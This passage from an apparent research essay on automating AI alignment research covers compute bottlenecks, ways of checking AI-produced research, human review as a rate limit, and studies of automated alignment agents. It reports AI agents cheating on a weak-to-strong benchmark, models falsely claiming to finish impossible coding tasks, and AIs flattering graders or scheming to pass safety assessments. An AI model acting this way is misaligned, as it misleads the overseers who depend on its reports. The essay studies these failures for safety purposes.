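If a person doing the same work would spend a tenth of the time waiting, the 12.5 serial years shrink to about two. If the person would wait half the time, they shrink to about half a year. Thinking faster hardly helps even when only a tenth of the time is spent waiting, since doubling s to 100 raises the overall speed-up only from 8.5 to 9.2. At a speed-up of 8.5, even the five-year pieces in Soares's toy project would take seven months each, so the copies would finish none of them before the window closed.

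Human researchers rarely sit idle during a run. They plan the next experiment, write up the last one or work on something else, so only waiting that holds up the next step should count as idle time. But a copy has 50 days of thinking time for every day a run lasts, and it will run out of useful things to do much sooner than a person would. An estimate of the copies' waiting based on researchers' idle time today would therefore probably be too low.

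Waiting reduces each copy's serial years of thought but leaves few chips idle, because the chips can run another copy in the meantime. In the 10% row, each copy thinks for only about 15% of the window, so the same chips could keep six or seven times as many copies busy. With a parallelization penalty of λ = 0.7, waiting cuts the example's 1,600 usable researcher-years to about 270. The additional copies would bring the total back to about 1,000, but each line of thought would still be only two years long.

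### Chips for thinking and chips for experiments

The additional copies would also need computing power for experiments. In the thought experiment behind the running example, 2 million of the company's 10 million H100s run the researchers, which leaves 8 million for everything else. Companies already have to divide their computing power between running AIs and running experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing power that runs coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

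In a year, the 200,000 copies do 10 million years' worth of thinking. If all 8 million remaining chips ran experiments, there would be 0.8 H100-years of computing (one H100 running for a year) for each year of thinking. An ordinary AI company with the same 10 million chips and 4,000 human researchers would have 2,500 H100-years for each year of a researcher's work.

If alignment gets 5% of the experimental chips as well as 5% of the copies, it has 400,000 H100s for three months, or 100,000 H100-years. In the thought experiment, better algorithms have reduced the computing needed to train a model about as good as GPT-4 to around 15,000 H100-hours, so the alignment researchers could train about 58,000 such models. But training the AI researchers took 200,000 times as many operations as training one of those models, or about 340,000 H100-years. Alignment's entire share of the chips would cover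 less than a third of one run at that scale.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

A researcher who thinks longer can pick better experiments, predict some results without running them, and stop bad runs early. Economists measure how far more of one input can make up for less of another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. A common formula for research is

research effort = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

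where K is the computing power available for experiments, L is the amount of research labor, and γ is the weight on computing power. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). Above 1, labor and computing power are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for any shortage of chips. Below 1, they are complements, and research effort hits a ceiling set by the chips. At zero, they are like left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other.

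In the running example, labor increases 2,500-fold, from 4,000 human researchers to 10 million years of thinking per year. If the number of chips stays the same and γ is one half, research effort rises about 650-fold at σ = 2, 50-fold at σ = 1 and only twofold at σ = 0.5. The parallelization penalty would reduce all three increases.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time, and they measured how much more of it the companies used per employee in response. They got σ = 2.58, which implies that researchers and computing power are strong substitutes.

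They then repeated the analysis, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs, and estimated σ = −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without more large experiments.

The two estimates disagree because computing operations got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. Companies bought far more operations per employee as the price fell, which looks as if they were replacing staff with computing. But their largest training runs grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a shrinking share of their money on staff. This suggests that they probably can't do without large experiments. Which estimate applies depends on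 whether researchers can learn much about full-scale results from experiments at a thousandth of the scale.

The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Their count of the near-frontier experiments a company can run depends on that assumption, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile, because it falls to 0.89, which would make computing power and labor complements, when they calculate the price of computing power differently.

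Both of them also worked on Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls their findings inconclusive. It cites an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much computing power as final training runs, not a third as much. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams random amounts of labor and computing power and compare their progress, perhaps using AI labor to save money. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

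Forecasters make different assumptions about how much AI progress depends on experimental computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats it as the only input to research, so halving its growth halves the growth of AI time horizons. When human labor is added to the model, with σ = 1, time horizon growth still falls by about 45%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves bottlenecks in experimental computing power out of its model but notes that they could slow AI progress. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed because small experiments may reveal little about much larger models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

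Direct tests have begun on a small scale. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight open-ended research problems. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same for every participant, wrote the code and ran it on one H100 for up to 40 hours of chip time. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much chip time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), so the model's better judgment saved about as much time as a chip 2.3 times as fast would have.

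More thinking helped too, but not by much. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current one finished first. It used chip time 1.38 times as efficiently as before, but the margin of error included no gain. These results are much closer to a factor of 2 than 50, and they come from small problems with quick, clear scores, where a bad experiment wastes few resources.

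### What researchers at AI companies expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them to imagine that 30 copies of every employee joined their company, each as skilled as the original and 30 times as fast, providing 900 times as much labor. The copies came with their own chips, and the company's computing power for experiments and training kept growing as before, so running the copies didn't take computing power away from experiments. Each researcher estimated how fast a past project would have gone with this extra labor and how long several years of normal AI progress would take.

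| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Speed-up of AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | about 3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly much more | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 10 |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 to 10 |

Most of the researchers said the main obstacle was how long experiments take to run. One said his company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Forethought summarizes the answers as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times, though the first researcher expected three years of progress to take two, a speed-up of only 1.5 times. If the copies' speed were the only thing that mattered, then by Amdahl's law a speed-up of 1.5 times would mean that two thirds of the time is spent waiting, and a speed-up of 20 times would mean under 2%.

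The researchers disagreed most about how much careful thought could save. One expected a 5% gain from running experiments at smaller scale wherever possible, while another expected a tenfold gain. Guesses about the gain from allocating chips and staff better ranged from 5% to somewhere between 10 and 100 times. One researcher warned that some methods work only in large models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, improved GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2.

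Forethought found the five through its own contacts and thinks they represent people who expect fast progress. Even so, three of them gave at least one overall estimate of 3 or less from 900 times the labor.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

The 20-fold speed-up in algorithms that shortened the window comes from Greenblatt and Lifland's comparison of three imaginary companies. All three have the same total computing power, 10 million H100-years, but very different amounts of labor. The last row is calculated from the others.

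| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | median at a leading company today | typical range at a leading company | world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| H100-years per year of a researcher's time | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp works at 50 times human speed, so it fits 50 years of work into one calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland reason that if SlowCorp's shortage of labor would slow progress at least tenfold, AutomatedCorp's abundance of labor should speed it up by at least a similar factor.

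One objection is that NormalCorp has already balanced its spending on chips and salaries. It is like a wheat farmer who would lose most of his crop if he lost nearly all his water, but would gain little from 100 times as much. The reply is that AI researchers now have about 10 million times as much computing power as in 2012, and research kept working throughout that increase, so computing power doesn't need to stay within a narrow range.

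A critic replied in the discussion that progress is limited by the number of near-frontier experiments rather than by raw computing power, and that this number had not grown. The same distinction separated Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. Greenblatt answered that methods developed on much smaller models, such as the transformer, are still in use. The automated company could also aim for a training run of 10²⁵ operations instead of a much larger one, so that it could run many experiments close to full scale. He estimated that the smaller run would give up a little over four years' worth of algorithmic progress. The critic granted that this could work but doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning models through experiments on models as small as GPT-2.

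The numbers also help show the force of one commenter's objection that today's research practices fit today's ratio of people to chips. A SlowCorp dropped into the present would fail partly because its 800 people would not know what to do with 625,000 H100s each. The commenter thought nobody could say how well a SlowCorp used to having that many chips per person would do, but that AutomatedCorp would probably adapt quickly because its researchers would have plenty of time to change their methods.

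This objection weakens the argument for a 10-fold speed-up but doesn't show that the true figure is small. If the whole gain came from speed, a 10-fold speed-up would require waiting to take up at most 8% of the copies' original working time, and a 20-fold speed-up at most 3%. Those shares seem low for a company whose largest runs take months. If most of the interviewed researchers are right, the stronger system would take longer to arrive than Greenblatt expects.

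### Alignment work with large runs, small models or none

All of this evidence is about making AI systems more capable. Little of today's alignment research involves experiments near the scale of training a frontier model, so a shortage of chips would probably slow it less than it would slow capabilities research.

Theoretical work, such as asking what it means for a system to have a goal or proving that a training method has some property, needs no chips beyond those that run the copies. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* separates this "conceptual" research from work that researchers can test by experiment. Copies doing it would keep their full 12.5 serial years. Soares thinks this work also needs the longest unbroken lines of thought, so it would gain the most from speed. However, people find its results harder to check.

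Other work uses models that already exist. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a trained network, while others look for inputs that make a model misbehave or test whether a second model can catch the misbehavior. These experiments may take minutes or hours because nobody has to train a large model first. Forethought's interviewees said that coding time, not chip time, usually limits small experiments. Copies can write code at full speed.

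Researchers wait longer for results once they have to train models themselves. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes a safety project that moved from toy models to real ones. Sweeps through different settings had taken less than an hour on the toy models, but jobs on the real models took more than three hours, and their results were harder to interpret. After the move, the author guessed that six to twelve months of better AI tools would speed up the work by only 1.5 to 2 times.

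Judgment is also less valuable when results are unclear. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four of their problems, and the two models they tested got roughly half as much out of each hour of chip time. Four problems are too few to be sure of the effect, but alignment researchers rarely have a scoring rule they trust.

Some questions may require experiments on a full-scale model. A small model that is incapable of deceiving its overseers can't be used to test whether a training method prevents deception. The example's alignment budget is too small for even one full-scale training run, but alignment researchers could study partly trained versions of the models that the rest of the company is building. One of those models would be the stronger AI, and by the time researchers could study it, little time would remain before it was finished.

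The next table puts rough numbers on these differences for the three-month window. The waiting shares are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Alignment work | Experiments needed | Share of a person's time spent waiting | Serial years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | none | none | 12.5 |
| Studying existing models | small | 10% | 2.1 |
| Training small models | medium | 50% | 0.5 |
| Testing at full scale | more than the whole budget | nearly all | almost none |

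If a shortage of chips slows capabilities research more than alignment research, it also helps alignment by delaying the stronger system. If closing the gap would take nine months at today's pace, a company whose copies triple its overall rate of progress has a window of three months. If the copies speed it up only 1.5 times, the first interviewee's lowest estimate, the window lasts six months, and each copy working on theory gets 25 serial years, just enough for the longest pieces in Soares's toy project. But a company short of chips would have a strong reason to take them away from alignment.

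## Checking the research

A research result is useful only if someone can tell that it is right. The running example's figure of 1,600 usable researcher-years depends on somebody picking out the one sound attempt in ten and discarding the rest. If nobody can, the developer won't know which tenth of the research to trust.

### Experiments, proofs and arguments

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks which kinds of alignment work people could check. Developers who can judge an AI's work can train it on their judgments. Even without that training, they can try several set-ups and keep the best. Where their judgment is weak, an AI with no bad intentions may still flatter its graders, cheat on tests, or produce work they can't evaluate.

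Some research can be judged by whether a number improved, such as how accurately a model predicts internet text. AI capabilities research has many such numbers. In biology and physics, people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but new data and mathematical checking eventually settle most disputes. Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is like these sciences. In one of his examples, researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways too. He expects people to judge such work about as well as they judge other sciences.

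Conceptual work is harder to check because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's examples include definitions of agency, accounts of how an AI might become dangerous, and overall safety strategies. Relativity was a conceptual advance in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't count as conceptual in his sense because physicists could test its predictions. Philosophy does count, and philosophers still disagree about most of their large questions. This is a problem for the proposal to use imitators, because their speed helps most with theory.

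Carlsmith proposes automating the checkable work first and using it to make the rest safe to automate. Copies that are good at experiments would test many ways of judging difficult research. For instance, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists who know little string theory would then try to reproduce those results with the model's help. The physicists might have two AIs debate each question, one arguing for the true answer and the other for a false one. If the physicists usually got the right answer, developers would have some reason to trust the same method on open questions. In philosophy, developers could plant subtle mistakes in arguments and test whether AI help lets people find the ones they had missed.

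Copies could also study how AI behavior carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. Developers could train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2 to get evidence about level 3. One commenter on the essay objected that this could fail even with an AI that isn't scheming. An AI that has learned to produce work that looks good to people will do as well on the first two levels as one that has learned to produce good work. The two will differ only at level 3, where people can't grade the work. Held-out results avoid part of this problem, because the right answer doesn't depend on what the graders find convincing.

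Another commenter doubted that ordinary science is as easy to check as Carlsmith supposes. The commenter had found two very different figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds, for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemicals after releasing them. Repeating the experiments would reproduce both figures, because the mistake was in an assumption about what one of them measured. People can usually verify such a mistake if an AI points it out, but they can't verify an AI's report that a paper has no mistakes. Carlsmith replied that AI companies will face this difficulty in every science they try to automate, so they will have good reason to solve it.

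It is uncertain how much depends on conceptual work. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test, but he assumes they will need such advances to make superintelligence safe.

### Why capabilities research may be easier to automate

In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai compared how people ultimately learn whether capabilities and alignment research have worked. Companies can judge capabilities by their AI revenue, and later by world production of chips and electricity, but people have only their own fallible judgment to assess alignment. A company can also recover from a failure in capabilities research and try again. Dai concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. The only society-wide remedy he saw was to slow capabilities research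 through laws and social pressure. Carlsmith basically agreed.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, argues that an AI can be trained on how its work turned out only if it is safe to find out. A developer can safely train a model with a new method and see whether it scores higher, but letting a stronger system act freely to see whether it is aligned could be catastrophic.

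One commenter objected to Carlsmith's hope that commercial pressure will solve the problem. The commenter imagined giving an AI $100,000 and promising it a reward if it turned the money into $1 billion. The owner would wait a year before paying, to look for fraud and other harm, and would never need to understand how the AI made the money. A company could automate much of the economy this way without getting any better at judging difficult research. The method doesn't work for alignment, because an AI that had taken control could take the reward.

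The running example uses a single quality factor, q = 0.1, for all the copies. If Dai is right, q is higher for the copies building the stronger system than for those trying to align it, so 0.1 may be too high for alignment even if it is right on average.

### A false all-clear without sabotage

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. People and AI agents do the research together and combine it into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the new generation, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even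 if the agents aren't sabotaging the research.

Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to misjudge, such as interpreting an experiment. Nobody can safely test a powerful AI by putting it in a position to do great harm. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, like honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the powerful AI.

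Another such task is combining evidence whose errors are correlated. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next AI isn't scheming, and each would miss a scheming AI half the time. If their errors were independent, all ten would miss it only once in about 1,000 cases. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every paper miss the problem. Then all ten would miss a scheming AI about 10% of the time. Someone who initially gave scheming a 50% chance should lower that to 9% after reading the papers, but would lower it to 0.1% if they treated the papers as independent. That estimate would be about 90 times too low, even if each paper were correct within its stated uncertainty.

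People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same errors. Agents will also produce far more research than people, with connections that are harder to trace, and some of it may use arguments that no human can follow.

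Models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. People can catch most such errors today. Reviewers might miss more errors in AI research than in human research, but this is still a prediction, and the paper does not measure it.

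In other sciences, researchers can recover from bad judgment because later work exposes it. Many 19th-century physicists believed that light traveled through an invisible medium called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea only after experiments and Einstein's theory undermined it. An alignment team that deploys a misaligned system may not get the chance to correct its mistake.

Pure imitators would avoid some of these problems, because their training doesn't reward winning approval and their mistakes would be more like a person's. But copies of one researcher would share that person's blind spots, so variety among the copies matters as much for checking research as for producing it.

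Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for tasks that people judge badly, and think both have unsolved problems. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to design better honesty tests by predicting the results of existing ones. But developers can't measure how well this works unless they can judge the harder task. They could also divide a hard judgment into easier parts for people to check, but some parts would still need difficult judgments, and no existing method is good at recombining parts whose errors are correlated.

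The paper suggests several experiments that could help. One team could hide errors in a set of papers while another tries to find them with AI assistance. Researchers could also give agents the notes and code from a finished project that was not in their training data, and compare their continuation with what the human researchers did. To reduce the amount of reading, an agent could replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to carry the same information. Its score would depend on how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from those studies alone.

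### Human review as a rate limit

Buying more chips does not make people read faster. Software companies have already run into this limit, and He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, measured it at one of them. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year. The paper covers 802 developers and about 196,000 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled and the total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

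| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that a person reviewed with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved twice as many without comment. The growth in changes and the fall in the share that received comments imply that people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many changes as before, so careful reading increased only about as fast as the number of reviewers.

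The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. That is some evidence that AI reviewers can take over part of the work without a sudden loss of quality, though He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects. The data also come from only one company, and people tend to discover faults in code when they use it, but may not discover faults in a safety argument until it is too late.

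Code review shows signs of the same problem. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes that people wrote with AI help were closed without explicit review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes how growing volume can tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews. It also quotes the company StrongDM's instructions to its agents, which forbid human review of code.

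A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought this undermined the whole plan, because research that needs people isn't really automated, and a developer can't quickly turn a large amount of computing power into a large amount of alignment research. Carlsmith replied that review need not delay the work, since people could read the research as the AIs produce it and step in only when they find a problem. He also distinguishes an alignment MVP from a *handoff*, the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in keeping the research safe and sound, and he expects human review to remain useful after an alignment MVP arrives.

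Carlsmith's reply works well if flaws are rare. If a reader takes a week to find a flaw, a copy running at 50 times human speed may have to throw away almost a year's work, which hardly matters if it happens once in the window. In the running example, though, nine attempts in ten fail, so copies that went ahead without waiting for the reader would mostly be building on mistakes, unless they had some other way of catching them.

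### Testing judgment on questions with known answers

People would have less to read if they had good reason to trust the copies' own judgment. AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer suggests a way to build that trust in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* (2025). He is responding to a worry he attributes to alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth that an AI trained on research people can't judge will repeat people's mistakes in a more polished form.

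Clymer would have graders score how an AI reaches its conclusions, including whether it responds sensibly to evidence and notices what it is unsure about. The graders would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrollment. Developers would then test the AI against known answers. They could leave everything after 2020 out of the training data and see whether the AI forecasts later events better than people can and discovers the main results of major research fields. They could also withhold the alignment research of 2020 to 2025 and see how much of it the AI reproduces. If the AI did well, the developers would have a group of such AIs research and debate important questions at length, and would follow the group's advice when it was likely to be better than their own judgment.

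Forecasts make a good test because events show whether they were right, whatever the graders think. Alignment research makes a weaker test because researchers disagree about which ideas from those years were good. One critic also pointed out that if the AI can tell original research from questions whose answers people know, it could behave well only on the questions they can check. Withholding enough knowledge to prevent this might make the AI useless for many kinds of research. Clymer accepts that the plan fails if the AI is badly misaligned to begin with, and that the AI must stay aligned as its work gets harder.

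In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), he applies the idea to imitators. An AI would simulate particular members of a developer's safety team doing the equivalent of several years of research on whether to entrust further safety work to another AI. If the simulations were faithful, the real people would have reached the same conclusion more slowly, so the developer would have no reason to prefer their opinion. Human readers would check faithfulness by sampling the simulated researchers' records, and monitoring programs would direct them to suspicious passages. Another team would insert errors to test these checks.

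Yudkowsky asked how an organization whose judges kept rewarding the wrong answers could get better judgment out of an AI than it had put in. Clymer proposed building up in small steps. A simulated researcher who could be trusted with three months of work would create and check one who could do six months, and so on up to decades. A critic objected that many three-month researchers can't always replace one who has worked for six months, and said that Ought, a research organization, had tried something similar without success. Clymer conceded that his scheme was probably far from the best. He expected AIs to find better methods, and thought the main job for humans was to make sure the first simulations weren't deceiving anyone.

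Random sampling is better at catching repeated faults than isolated ones. If readers look at a random 1% of the records, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of 300 faulty passages, but only a 1% chance of seeing a single faulty passage on which the whole conclusion depends. They also have to recognize the fault when they see it. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed testing this by giving safety researchers faulty AI work without telling them and counting how many noticed. The proposal's author now thinks the test mostly wouldn't work as designed and isn't seriously pursuing it.

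### The running example with human readers

Let R be the number of people who read full time during the window, and *r* the time they need to check a piece of work, as a fraction of the time a person would need to do it. If people have to check every result, then at most

usable researcher-years = R × T × q / *r*

Suppose that 100 people, four times as many as were on OpenAI's Superalignment team, check the copies' research, and that checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work. In three months they put in 25 person-years, enough to check 250 researcher-years of output, which 20 of the 10,000 alignment copies produce in the same time. If a tenth of that output is sound, the readers end up with 25 usable researcher-years, as much as they could have produced by doing the research themselves. The imitators help only if *r*, the time it takes to check work as a fraction of the time it takes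 to do it, is smaller than *q*, the fraction of attempts that succeed.

The next table leaves out the parallelization penalty. In the last column, each copy has its own reader and waits for approval before continuing, which limits its speed just as waiting for an experiment does.

| Time to check, as a share of time to do (*r*) | Usable researcher-years with 100 readers | Serial years if each step waits for a reader |
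|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 250 | 8.3 |
| 0.001 | 2,500 | 11.9 |

Which row of the table applies depends on the kind of work. If a program can check a proof, a person needs to read little more than the statement of the theorem, so *r* may be close to the bottom of the table. One of Clymer's critics found that finding and fixing a language model's mistakes in mathematics and unusual algorithms seemed to take longer than doing the work from scratch, which would put *r* above 1.

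AI reviewers could raise the yield by removing bad work before people read it. If half of the work people read were sound, instead of a tenth, the 25 usable researcher-years would become 125. But reviewers based on the same model would tend to miss the errors that the copies make most often.

Hiring more people wouldn't solve the problem either. With *r* at 0.1, checking everything the 10,000 copies produce in three months would take 50,000 people qualified to judge alignment research. If the 100 readers did all the checking, they would have about 24 minutes for each year of a copy's work.

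When reading is the bottleneck, running more copies or running them faster adds no usable research. Only more readers, quicker checking, better work or more time would help. With *r* at 0.1, the same 100 people would get 200 usable researcher-years from a two-year window, eight times as many as from three months.

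## What automated alignment researchers have delivered so far

Companies and academics have already used AI agents for alignment research, mostly on problems where a program can score every attempt without human review. None of these agents is a pure imitator, because they run on commercial language models trained heavily with reinforcement learning. They are early attempts at an alignment MVP, so the experiments are better evidence about AI labor in general than about copies of people.

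### Nine agents and one score

Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of the problem of supervising an AI smarter than its supervisors. A weak model stands in for the people and a stronger one for the superhuman system. The weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. Researchers look for training methods that make the strong model perform better than the weak model that taught it.

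Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and their task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here *student* and *teacher* are the two models' test scores, and *ceiling* is the score the student would get if trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time has a PGR of 0.5.

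Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, working a total of 800 hours at $22 an hour.

Each agent had its own workspace, could train models and submit predictions for scoring as often as it liked, and shared its findings on a forum. Each also started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. These suggestions mattered a great deal. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that a team without them soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the human result. A fixed workflow also seemed to hold the agents back, because it kept them from trying a test that needed little compute before a full training run.

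The 0.97 is probably too high. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions let the agents, in effect, tune their methods to the test. The agents also cheated. Some trained the same model with many random seeds and kept the best result. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On math problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the code to find the right answer. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents got around the patches meant to stop them. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries.

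The methods carried over to other tasks unevenly. The best one scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, still twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. In the only production test, Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The half-point gain was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied it too crudely. They also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the models and data used to develop them.

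Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them, so *r*, the time to check work as a fraction of the time to do it, was well below 1. They expect *r* to rise if developers reward agents only for their scores, because the agents may then find methods that work for reasons nobody understands.

People chose the study's problem, built the score, proposed research directions and caught the cheating. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing directions was their only meaningful role. This understates their part, but it raises the question of whether agents still need the directions.

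### Ten failures that benchmarks already measure

Anthropic tested this next in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which covered ten known ways for models to misbehave, including lying under pressure, flattering the user, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to train the behavior out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, an agent read a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard, wrote up a method before seeing any result, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip.

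Chen and colleagues scored the agents on three to five public benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the method had closed, then took the geometric mean. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%, and a method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero. This penalizes methods that fix only one narrow version of the failure. They also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's results in general knowledge, math or following instructions.

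The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for flattery, and 96%, for exploiting loopholes in a goal. On all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimized for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

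For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had an average of two and a half years' experience in technical AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. These participants submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For lying, Anthropic reports that the agents closed about 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human ideas averaged 20%. But the agents' best method did only about 20% better than the best human idea.

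Chen and colleagues do not treat this comparison as a direct contest. The human researchers had to submit a written plan without testing or revising it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. A researcher allowed a single half-hour test would have seen the problem and tried something else. On the other four failures, the agents took 8.6 hours to get ahead. Chen and colleagues also say that researchers at leading companies might have had stronger ideas with more time and better resources. They see the result as support for a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

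Starting from human ideas didn't help. Thirty teams that each started from one of the human ideas did about as well as thirty that chose their own starting points. On jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), the researchers also gave five agents five different human ideas. Teams with these ideas tried a wider range of methods at first, but that difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, and teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

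This seems to contradict the first study, where different starting points made a large difference. The later agents ran on a newer model and began by reading a survey of the field, so they may not have needed different starting points. The first study also compared only one team of each kind, while the jailbreak test used seven. Or jailbreaks may have well-known remedies, and variety may matter more on problems where known remedies fail. When a judge accepted only methods it rated surprising, the agents improved their score on flattery from 23% to 34% and matched their earlier 41% on power-seeking. In the simulated conversations, though, the surprising method was much better for power-seeking and worse for flattery.

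Neither study measured how results change with the number of agents. The nearest evidence is a single run in which the five agents couldn't read one another's results and closed 17% of the gap instead of 23%. The agents also tended to agree with one another. For flattery, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique.

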